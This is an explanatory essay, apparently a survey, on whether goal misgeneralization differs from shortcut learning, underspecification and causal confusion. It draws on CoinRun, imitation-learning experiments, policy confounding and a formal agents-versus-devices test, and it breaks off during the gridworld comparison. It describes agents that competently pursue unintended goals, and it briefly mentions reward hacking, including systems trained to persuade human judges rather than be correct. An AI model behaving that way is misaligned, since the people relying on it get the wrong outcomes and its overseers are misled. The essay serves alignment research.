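# Goal misgeneralization, shortcut learning and underspecification: one phenomenon or several?

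## One failure with four names

A machine learning system can do well in training for a reason its designers did not intend, and then fail when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that recognizes cows on grassland but fails when the cow stands somewhere unusual, such as a beach, because it relied on the grass. Researchers have several names for this kind of failure. *Shortcut learning*, *underspecification* and *causal confusion* come from mainstream machine learning. *Goal misgeneralization* comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend. The term applies to systems that stay capable in the new conditions but act as if they pursued a goal nobody intended. Researchers disagree about whether the newer name adds anything to the older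 ones. A simple video game is a good place to start, because papers have used the same result from it under all four names.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a small figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates many different levels, so a player can't succeed by memorizing a few. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first posted in 2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play the game from the pixels on the screen. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the networks learned to get there reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The networks still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

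"Ignored" needs qualifying, because a player that runs from left to right will bump into many coins on the way. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment and found that the standard player still picked up the moved coin in more than half of the levels. But a baseline player did nearly as well, and skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference. The number of coins collected is therefore weak evidence of what the player is pursuing. Better evidence comes from levels where the player doesn't leave its path to get a coin it could only reach by doing so.

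The training method here is *reinforcement learning*, which works by trial and error. A program, the *agent*, observes its surroundings, takes an action, and occasionally receives a number, the *reward*. Training adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In CoinRun, touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the attempt, and everything else gives 0. Training produces a *policy*, the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Nobody writes a goal into the policy. The reward only serves to select among policies, so if two policies collect the same reward in training, the training process favors neither, even if they would act differently elsewhere.

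The training levels come from a certain range of possible levels, the *training distribution*. Researchers usually check a trained system on new examples from that same distribution. In CoinRun, these would be unseen levels with the coin still at the far right, and a policy that simply runs right would pass. A level with the coin in the middle is *out of distribution*, meaning its conditions differ from those of the training data. Geirhos and colleagues stress that tests within the distribution cannot distinguish between rules that agree there, so telling them apart requires a test where the rules disagree.

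In the training levels, reaching the coin always coincided with reaching the end of the level. This is a *spurious correlation*, a link that holds in the training data but not in general. Geirhos and colleagues describe an example outside games, a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. In CoinRun, the spurious correlation creates a *proxy goal*, reaching the right-hand end, which earns as much reward in training as the *intended goal*, getting the coin. The two goals require different behavior only when the coin is moved.

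The training reward cannot explain why the agent learned the proxy, since both policies fit that reward. Geirhos and colleagues show that a network's architecture can affect which solution it learns, using a toy problem similar to CoinRun. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network learned location, and when the researchers changed the positions, its answers were no better than guesses. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used location, so it would have learned a different solution from the same pictures.

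This tendency of a model and its training method to favor some of the solutions that fit the data over others is called *inductive bias*. In CoinRun it evidently favored going to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found the same behavior across several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain it. They expect a model to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on features that are simpler for the model or provides more frequent feedback. The basic experiment doesn't show which of these mattered in CoinRun.

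### The same agent under each name

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. The CoinRun agent fits this definition because it learned the rule "go to the end of the level", which works only when the coin is there. Like the network in the stars and moons example, it responded to a location when it should have responded to an object.

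*Underspecification* describes the training process rather than the trained model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the training distribution that was not used in training. These models can behave very differently once deployed. In these terms, the CoinRun training levels left open whether the agent should head for the coin or for the end of the level, and training produced an agent that heads for the end.

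The classic illustration of *causal confusion* comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two networks that learn to drive by copying a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered, and it drives better. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network that can see it learns to brake only when the light is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause. This rule appears to work on recorded drives because the human does the braking in them. *ReCCoVER* (2022) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where it means that an agent relies on correlations that may not hold in every situation it can meet. On this description, the CoinRun agent treats reaching the end of the level as what earns the reward, when the reward actually came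 from getting the coin, which was always at the end during training.

*Goal misgeneralization*, the newest of the four names, adds a condition about skill. Langosco and colleagues use it for cases where an agent keeps its capabilities out of distribution yet pursues the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines it by the same two features. The CoinRun agent, for example, kept its ability to cross a level but used it to reach the end instead of the coin. "Goal" here describes behavior. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent "appears to optimize" a different reward, which does not commit them to any particular mechanism inside the network.

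All of these descriptions are true of one agent. They seem to conflict because researchers relate them in incompatible ways. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) write in *HackAtari* that in deep reinforcement learning, shortcut learning "is referred to as goal misgeneralization", which makes the two terms synonyms. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) say causal confusion can make an agent pursue an incorrect goal, with CoinRun as the example, so they treat goal misgeneralization as one possible result of causal confusion. Langosco and colleagues describe underspecification in their own CoinRun levels as part of the reason the wrong goal emerged.

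*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to organize the older vocabulary, finds that researchers generally use "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" informally. Some of the disagreement over the newer name comes from this loose usage.

### Agents that get stuck, and rewards that are wrong

An agent can also fail to get the coin because it falls into lava or gets stuck on an obstacle. Langosco and colleagues count this as a failure of capability, because the agent reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. *Capability misgeneralization* means that a system no longer acts competently towards any goal in new conditions. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate it by changing the contrast of the picture that the CoinRun agent receives. An agent that blunders because the picture looks strange and an agent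 that runs smoothly past the coin may both score low, so someone has to look at what each agent does to tell them apart.

Sometimes the kind of failure is arguable even after examining the agent's behavior. Delfosse and colleagues discuss agents that learned to play Pong by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which works as long as the opponent also follows the ball. The researchers changed the game so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This should not make the game harder, and human players did about as well as before, but the average score of one kind of agent fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Delfosse and colleagues present this agent as misaligned, alongside the CoinRun agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) discusses the same habit in Pong under the heading of misalignment and shortcut learning. But one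 could equally say that an agent that cannot return a ball without watching its opponent never had the full skill of playing Pong. CoinRun is a clearer example because the skill of crossing a level is easy to separate from the choice of where to go.

A different problem arises when the reward is wrong. Suppose the designers of the CoinRun agent had rewarded it for every step to the right. An agent that ran past the coin would then have done what the reward encouraged, and the mistake would have been the designers'. Alignment researchers call this *specification gaming*, *reward hacking* or *goal misspecification*. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game to avoid losing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a case in which feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges that their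 answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The report presents this alongside the CoinRun agent, its example of goal misgeneralization.

The CoinRun reward is correct because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, the agent receives it if and only if it collects the coin. To tell a faulty reward from goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues propose scoring the unwanted behavior with the reward function from training. The behavior scores well if the reward is faulty and poorly if the goal has misgeneralized. The CoinRun agent gets no reward when it runs past the coin, so its failure is goal misgeneralization.

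Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe an even plainer mismatch between reward and behavior. Their agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, another player, an expert, visited them correctly, so following the expert earned reward. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with a player that took the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that player too, even though it could observe that it was losing points. The underlying research paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), therefore classes the phenomenon as a failure of robustness that can occur even when the designers' specification is correct.

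In the training levels, running right earned the reward as reliably as getting the coin did. It was still a reward for getting the coin, because the reward function also covers levels outside training, and in a level with the coin in the middle it rewards getting the coin, not running to the right. Training lacked such levels, so the natural fix is to change the levels, for instance by placing a few coins randomly, and keep the same reward. In the paused Tetris game, by contrast, more practice under the same reward could have made the pausing more reliable.

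I find no such clean division in the older vocabulary.

Geirhos and colleagues count the Tetris program as a shortcut learner, so their term covers faulty rewards as well as misleading training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the two problems can also occur together, since designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalize badly even from that imperfect goal.

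### Three views of the name

There are three views on whether "goal misgeneralization" describes anything that the older terms don't. On the first, it doesn't, because the CoinRun agent is an ordinary case of shortcut learning that happens to involve an agent. On the second, competent pursuit of a wrong goal is a separate kind of failure with its own causes and dangers, and the older terms don't distinguish it from plain incompetence. On the third, the terms are compatible, since one describes a training process, another a learned rule, another a mistake about causes, and the newest the resulting behavior.

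## First view: the older terms already cover it

Before Langosco and colleagues first posted their CoinRun results in 2021, machine learning researchers had published three accounts of systems that do well in training for the wrong reason. The founding papers on causal confusion, shortcut learning and underspecification appeared in 2019 and 2020, and each offers an explanation that fits the CoinRun agent. On the first view, alignment researchers found a known problem in a game-playing agent and gave it a new name. The strength of this case depends on what the older papers showed, and on whether they studied agents at all or only image classifiers.

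### Causal confusion in agents that copy an expert

The earliest of the three papers, by de Haan and colleagues, is about agents trained by *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to act from recordings of an expert. In the simplest method, the network receives what the expert saw at each moment and learns to predict what the expert did. Some features of the recordings caused the expert's actions, but others only accompanied them, such as a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Once the network drives the car itself, no human presses the brake to turn the light on, so a network that relies on the light doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

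Causal confusion, in this paper's sense, occurs when an imitator fails because it has mistaken the causes of the expert's actions. The definition of a cause relies on *interventions*, in which someone sets a variable from outside instead of observing it. Switching the dashboard light on by hand would not make the driver brake, but putting a pedestrian in the road would. The usual notation is p(A | do(X)) for the probability of action A when someone sets X, and p(A | X) for the probability of A when X happens to occur. A network that copies recordings learns p(A | X), but it needs p(A | do(X)) as soon as its own actions start to change what it sees.

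To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations for each of two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One network received the normal observations. The other also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. An expert's previous action tends to predict the next one, but it doesn't help in choosing what to do. Both networks reached almost zero error on recordings not used in training. When the networks had to act on their own, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never caught up. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better than the other network but played worse.

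The paper also reinterprets an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared a network that saw the car's past positions with one that did not. The first made better predictions on held-out recordings, but it drove little more than half the distance (144.92 against 268.95) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). It also had more collisions, though these counts varied a lot. This evidence is less direct, because the original experimenters had not tested whether causal confusion was responsible. In the control tasks and Atari games, however, the researchers had planted the misleading feature themselves, as *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out. That paper studies a form of the problem that occurs without a planted feature, in which an imitator that sees several past moments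 can work out the expert's last action and learns to repeat it.

Researchers still study causal confusion under that name. *GABRIL* (2025) calls it a common problem in training neural networks and tries to reduce it by using records of where human players looked.

This work supports the first view because it concerns agents whose actions affect what happens next, and because it explains how the worse agent can score better on held-out data. It is less helpful in explaining the competence seen in goal misgeneralization, because most of the confused imitators played badly and nothing in their scores suggests that they were competently pursuing another goal.

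### Shortcut learning as a general account

Geirhos and colleagues argued more broadly in 2020 that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of a single problem, much as the tides and falling objects seemed unrelated until Newton explained both. They listed several names that researchers had already given the problem, including *dataset bias* and the *Clever Hans effect*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it. They were trying to bring these names together, and a supporter of the first view can regard goal misgeneralization as another name for the same problem.

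They define shortcuts through an ordering of *decision rules*, which turn an input into an output. They begin with all possible rules and remove those that fail on the training data. Some of the remaining rules fail on new examples from the same distribution because they fit accidents of the training examples. Shortcuts are the rules that pass this second test but fail when conditions change. What is left is the intended solution. The table below applies the ordering to the stars and moons problem and extends it to CoinRun.

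| Kind of rule | Training examples | New examples, same distribution | Changed conditions | Stars and moons | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Fails | Fails | Fails | Answer "star" whenever a white pixel appears | Stand still |
| Overfitting | Works | Fails | Fails | Memorize the training pictures | Memorize the moves for each training level |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails | Go by location | Run to the right-hand end |
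| Intended solution | Works | Works | Works | Go by shape | Get the coin |

The CoinRun agent fits the third row as defined, because the ordering depends only on which tests a rule passes. It doesn't matter whether the rule labels a picture or moves a figure through a level, or whether the system looks skilled or helpless when it fails.

Even so, Geirhos and colleagues do address skill. They observe that networks with shortcuts often generalize very well, only not as people want. Standard image classifiers label certain abstract patterns of curves as guitars with high confidence, and they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. These networks still work in the sense that they apply a rule consistently to pictures unlike any they have seen. Geirhos and colleagues call this "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". Langosco and colleagues later wrote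 something close to this about agents, and the earlier description is probably the best single piece of evidence that the idea of a competent failure already existed in 2020.

The paper also gives a reason to be wary of the word "goal". It describes rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they had seemed to be telling colors apart, which was surprising because rats have poor color vision. Under a rule called Morgan's Canon, psychologists should not explain an animal's behavior by a higher mental process when a lower one is enough. Geirhos and colleagues propose a version for machine learning, that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut can explain its performance. By the same reasoning, if "it runs right" explains what the CoinRun agent does, nobody needs to add that it has the goal of reaching the end.

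This extension has a weakness, because the canon forbids the higher explanation only when the simpler one is adequate. An agent that only pressed the right-hand key would soon hit an obstacle or an enemy. The CoinRun agent jumps and dodges in levels it has never seen, so an adequate explanation has to include the fact that these varied moves all take it towards the end of the level. That makes the supposedly simpler explanation hard to distinguish from one that refers to a goal.

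Geirhos and colleagues apply their account to agents. Besides the program that paused Tetris, they discuss robots that learn in a simulation and then fail in the real world because, they argue, the robots adapted to details of the simulation. Their paper is a synthesis of other people's findings, and its own demonstration is the small network that sorted stars from moons. The paper shows how naturally the concept extends to agents, but evidence about how agents actually fail has to come from other work.

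### Underspecification and the choice between equal models

A shortcut passes the same tests as the intended solution, and D'Amour and colleagues argue that training often has no basis for favoring one over the other. Some of the equally accurate models it could return may rely on the right features. But if training responds only to the error, it cannot distinguish those models from the rest, and which one it returns depends on arbitrary details such as the random numbers at the start.

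The paper first illustrates this with a standard model of an epidemic, where the mathematics is simple enough to follow. Let N be the size of the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease and I the number now infected. The model has two unknown quantities, a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D.

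Early in the epidemic almost everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine this difference but not β and D separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with infections lasting ten days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, as does a transmission rate of 0.7 per day with infections lasting two days. Both fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting.

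They then looked for the same effect in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images they performed nearly identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, however, the copies varied only about twice as much as on ordinary images.

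One of the medical cases concerns a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The researchers trained ten versions that differed only in their random starting values at the last stage of training, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The versions differed more in accuracy on these photographs than on the standard test. Some extra variation was likely because there were only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test indicated that sample size was unlikely to explain all of it (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared two versions whose stated probabilities were about equally reliable for the familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability for the new one. A hospital that ran only the usual test could not have known which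 of the two it had.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, and had each one rate the similarity of pairs of sentences. Overall quality hardly varied, but some versions relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about professions. The correlation between a version's similarity scores and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Chance can therefore partly determine how much a model relies on a shortcut. The researchers conclude that shortcut learning can be a symptom of underspecification, but they distinguish this from structural failures, in which the best predictor on the training data has to use the wrong feature.

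CoinRun fits the definition of underspecification, but it fits the typical evidence less well. D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by finding that models trained the same way behave differently, whereas the CoinRun agents from several seeds all ran to the end. Their consistency doesn't show that the levels determined what the agent should learn, because the detection method, which the researchers describe as conservative, can miss cases where every run has the same inductive bias. But their consistency does mean that underspecification explains only why the wrong policy was possible, and something else has to explain why the agents learned it so reliably.

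### Agents that create the misleading correlation

In all these cases, the misleading correlation was in the data from the start, or at least in the expert's recordings. A critic of the first view might object that reinforcement learning agents are different because they produce their own training data by acting. Research on *policy confounding* examines this difference and still uses the older terms for the result.

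Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, describe a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at its far end. At the start the agent sees a green or a purple signal. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal of that color and a penalty of 1 for reaching the other. At first the agent has to remember the signal to choose correctly. But if it settles into taking the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it can forget the signal and choose based on its position. The connection between path and color comes from the agent's own habit, not from the design of the maze.

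The researchers trained agents in the normal maze and tested them in one with a patch of ice in the middle, which made them slip from one path to the other. Performance dropped because the agents' policy relied on their position to choose the goal, and after they slipped, their position indicated the wrong one.

The formal definition of policy confounding uses the same idea of intervention as the work on causal confusion. While the agent follows its habit, reaching the green goal always gives a reward of 1. If someone places the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward may be 1 or −1. Policy confounding is present when the information a policy uses predicts one outcome under the agent's usual behavior and another under such an intervention.

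If habits are the cause, agents that learn from more varied experience should do better, and Suau and colleagues tested this with two training methods. PPO learns only from attempts made by the current policy, while DQN learns from a store of past attempts, including early, clumsy ones. In three small mazes, averaged over ten runs, the PPO agents at first improved in the altered test version, then got worse as they settled on one route. The DQN agents did well in both versions. When the researchers cut the DQN store in the icy maze from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, so that it held only recent behavior, those agents got worse too. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it all comes from toy mazes, and the researchers leave open how far the problem extends to realistic tasks.

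In a second maze, the agent has to pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training it always passes the key first, so it has the key whenever it is near the door. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, explains that an agent relying on its position will fail when it starts next to the door, because it heads for the door without the key. Suau also imagines an office robot that has learned to fetch coffee and, as a separate task, to make copies in the printer room. When an obstacle in the corridor forces it to carry the coffee back through the printer room, it returns with an unwanted photocopy as well.

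An alignment researcher could say that the robot competently pursued the wrong goal. Suau calls its behavior a habit that rests on a spurious correlation, which accounts for the facts. The example is imaginary, but it shows that the older terms can describe an agent that skillfully does the wrong thing, not only one that acts incompetently.

Suau and colleagues distinguish their work from that of Langosco and colleagues by where the misleading correlations come from. They write that Langosco and colleagues deliberately built the correlations into the training levels, while in their own experiments the agents help to create them. But they treat the failure in both cases as reliance on a spurious correlation, so they see CoinRun as a familiar kind of problem.

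Researchers also describe much newer agents in terms of shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies agents that answer factual questions by searching the web and mathematical questions by running code. In training, the factual questions came with a particular text cue. When the cue appeared next to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web, although the question required code.

The measure of this failure comes from research on classifiers. It groups the questions by correct answer and by whether the cue is present, then subtracts the average error from the error in the worst group. An agent that follows the cue can have a low average error but a very high error on mathematical questions that contain it. CoinRun is a more extreme case because the coin was at the end of every training level, so the group that would have exposed the agent, levels with the coin elsewhere, was empty.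 *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* counts such perfect correlations as spurious too, so under its definition the older term covers CoinRun.

### A common cause, a common description or the same thing

The older concepts fit the CoinRun agent, but this alone does not make them equivalent to goal misgeneralization. Equivalence could mean that the phenomena have the same cause, that the same words can describe both, or that there is only one phenomenon. The arguments in the literature support these three claims to very different degrees.

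The case for a common cause is the best developed. Chen and colleagues count a wrong goal among the possible results of causal confusion, and they note that earlier work had treated such confusion as something that prevents an agent from learning goal-directed behavior at all. A stronger claim is that goal misgeneralization is a direct consequence of causal confusion. On this account, two things occur together in training, such as touching the coin and reaching the end of the level, but the reward depends on only one of them. If the other is easier to learn, the agent comes to treat it as the source of the reward and pursues it instead. The reward adds to the ambiguity because a single number can carry only a little information about what the designers intended, and many different tasks would have produced the same numbers in training.

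Unlike a bare reference to spurious correlation, this account gives a condition for when the failure should occur. It also requires a change to the original concept. For de Haan and colleagues, confusion is about the causes of an expert's actions, but CoinRun has no expert, so the confusion has to be about the causes of the reward instead. The change is reasonable, but it raises the question of whether the agent could correct its own mistake, since a reinforcement learning agent can try things out and may discover what causes what. Trying things out was of little use in CoinRun, because no action could move the coin away from the end of the level, but it might let an agent correct itself in a richer environment.

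Even if causal confusion does cause goal misgeneralization, that does not show they are the same phenomenon. The imitators that saw the previous action were confused about causes but did not become skilled at anything else. Causal confusion therefore sometimes leads to a wrong goal and sometimes just to bad play, and the account would need a further condition to distinguish the two cases.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give a broader causal account that links all the older terms. Training data are a finite sample of the world, so features that occur together in the data may occur separately elsewhere. Far more models fit the sample than would be correct in general, so the learning problem is underspecified. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which leads them to exploit the features that coincide, and this is shortcut learning. Their example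 is a program that learns to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them. They intend the account to hold for every kind of machine learning, and it needs no extra step for agents, as the first view would predict. However, it explains misgeneralization in general and does not address when a misgeneralizing system will look purposeful.

Even *Goal Misgeneralization*, one of the papers that established the new term, supports a common description. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues write that spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization", and they go through well-known cases. For the pneumonia program that learned to recognize hospitals, they give the intended goal as "detect pneumonia" and the misgeneralized goal as "detect hospital". A program for diagnosing skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained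 a ruler, so its misgeneralized goal was to detect rulers. In a study that claimed to identify criminals from their faces, which Shah and colleagues say they do not endorse, the program may have detected smiles. A classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies learned to detect snow, because its makers had deliberately chosen wolf pictures with snow in them.

If "detect hospital" is a goal, the standard examples of shortcut learning are also examples of goal misgeneralization, and the two terms seem to differ little. But the appendix only says that one *can* describe the classifiers this way. Doing so also weakens the requirement that a system showing goal misgeneralization keep its capabilities. The capability listed for all four classifiers is "image feature detection", which almost any working classifier has, so the requirement excludes very little in these cases. One could conclude either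 that the new term never differed much from the old one, or that it stops being useful when researchers stretch it to cover classifiers.

In the main text, Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a strict subset of generalization failures. Their example of a failure outside that subset is the agent that visits colored spheres. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, so it failed to generalize but did not pursue a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues likewise call goal misgeneralization a type of out-of-distribution robustness failure. Both papers thus agree with the first view that goal misgeneralization belongs to a known category of failure, but they use the new term for only part of that category.

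The mathematics also supports the first view. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes two settings of a model's parameters that both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Inductive bias and chance determine which one training finds. This is essentially the definition of underspecification. An example in another appendix shows the overlap. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from her past choices, by giving a weight to price, number of stops and flying at night. Alice dislikes all three, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. But in the training examples she happened to choose direct night flights, because the alternatives had stops. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well, and an assistant that learned them would prefer expensive night flights. As in the epidemic model, the data fix some combinations of the unknown quantities and leave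 others open. Shah and colleagues classify the example as goal misgeneralization, but it also fits what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification.

A later formal treatment has a close parallel in classification. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In training, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so in most levels going to the corner is as good as going to the cheese. Suppose the two goals require different behavior in a share α of the training levels, and the total reward in a level always lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training tolerates an average loss of α, it may return the corner-seeking mouse.

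The same calculation applies to a classifier that detects grass instead of cows. If grass gives the wrong answer in a share α of the training pictures, the classifier's error rate is α, and training that tolerates this error may produce it. The calculation doesn't require an agent. Still, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call goal misgeneralization only "similar to" shortcut learning, because it emphasizes shortcut reward functions instead of shortcut policies. Saying that the mouse has learned to act as if the reward were for reaching the corner is a claim about what it would do in any maze, including mazes where reaching the corner takes moves it never made in training.

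Few people openly argue that the terms name exactly the same phenomenon. The plainest statement of this view is still the one in *HackAtari*, which reports a usage without arguing for it. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) uses "shortcut learning", "misalignment" and "misgeneralization" for the same habit in Pong, again without discussing whether they differ. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) comes close to equating the terms by defining goal misgeneralization as what happens when some features predict the reward in training but not out of distribution. It omits the condition that the agent must remain capable, so the definition fits any reinforcement learning agent that relies on a spurious correlation. However, the paper reserves the term for agents that receive the true reward in training and treats mistakes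 in a learned reward as a separate problem.

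## Second view: competent pursuit of a wrong goal is a separate kind of failure

Langosco and colleagues accept much of the first view, and even compare their agents to models that rely on unreliable features, but they deny that such failures are all alike. Supporters of the second view think researchers need to distinguish a system that stops doing anything sensible from one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

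jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, argued that research on robustness had mostly overlooked the difference. It typically dealt with systems that either performed well in new conditions or failed to take useful actions, and the CoinRun agent did neither.

Both views accept that goal misgeneralization is a strict subset of generalization failures. A subset justifies its own name only if there is a workable test for membership and some reason to think its members belong together. Proponents of the second view have proposed two tests, one based on probabilities and one based on what a system could do after a little extra training.

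### Agents, devices and the probability of a path

When jbkjr and Langosco first presented the CoinRun results, they defined "goal" informally, as whatever the agent appeared to be optimizing to someone who explained its behavior by intentions. The 2022 paper defined the term formally, using a method borrowed from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), who asked in *Agents and Devices* when it makes sense to describe a system by its goal.

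Their answer depends on comparing two ways to describe a system. One can treat it as a *device* and list its response to every input, or treat it as an *agent* and work out its actions from what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls along a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

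The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. Describing it fully as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. By this standard the CoinRun network can count as an agent too, although it only turns each picture into an action. Langosco and colleagues stress that a goal can misgeneralize without *mesa-optimization*, in which a model learns to run its own optimization process. They also stress that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

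To turn the comparison into a calculation, let τ stand for a *trajectory*, the record of what an agent encountered and did in one attempt. Each possible goal is a reward function R with a prior weight η_agt(R), which expresses how plausible the goal is before anyone has seen the behavior. For each goal, p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing it would produce this trajectory. The weighted average over all the goals is the *agent mixture*:

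p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

The *device mixture* does the same for devices, where each device d is a fixed rule for responding to inputs:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d).

Under this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new conditions and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there. The first condition rules out policies that succeed, since they also look like agents, and the second rules out policies that fail without acting like agents. Bayes' rule can then be used to estimate which goal the policy is pursuing, because the probability of each goal R is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

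The averaging matters because, with enough rules to choose from, some device will reproduce any trajectory exactly. The more rules a mixture contains, the less weight each one gets, so a single perfect match among billions contributes little. Suppose an agent makes 20 moves in a maze with 400 squares, and the assumption that it is heading for one particular square predicts each move with probability 0.9. If that square has a prior weight of 1/400, it alone contributes 0.9²⁰/400, or about 3 in 10,000, to the agent mixture. If the devices on average predict the moves no better than chance among four directions, the device mixture gives the trajectory a probability of 1/4²⁰, or about 1 in a trillion.

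### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a *gridworld*, a simple environment that here is a 20-by-20 grid of squares. The system can move up, down, left or right. Every square it can reach is a possible goal, and all goals have the same prior weight. A device responds only to its own last move and to the type of square in front of it, which may be empty, a wall, the start or the goal. These inputs have 16 combinations, and a device can assign any of four moves to each, so there are 4¹⁶ possible devices, or about 4.3 billion. The calculation allows agents to sometimes depart from their best move and devices from their usual one, and it averages over how often they do so.

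The researchers compared four types of trajectory, all of which they generated by explicit rules, without training a network. In the table, a smaller −log p means a more probable trajectory.

| Type | How the system moves | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Takes the shortest path to a fixed goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | The goal has moved, but the system takes the shortest path to the old location | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
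| Capability failure | Starts in an unfamiliar place and moves randomly, unless it happens upon the path it knows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust policy | Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The last column follows from the two before it. Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices equal prior probability, so the probability that a system is an agent is

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

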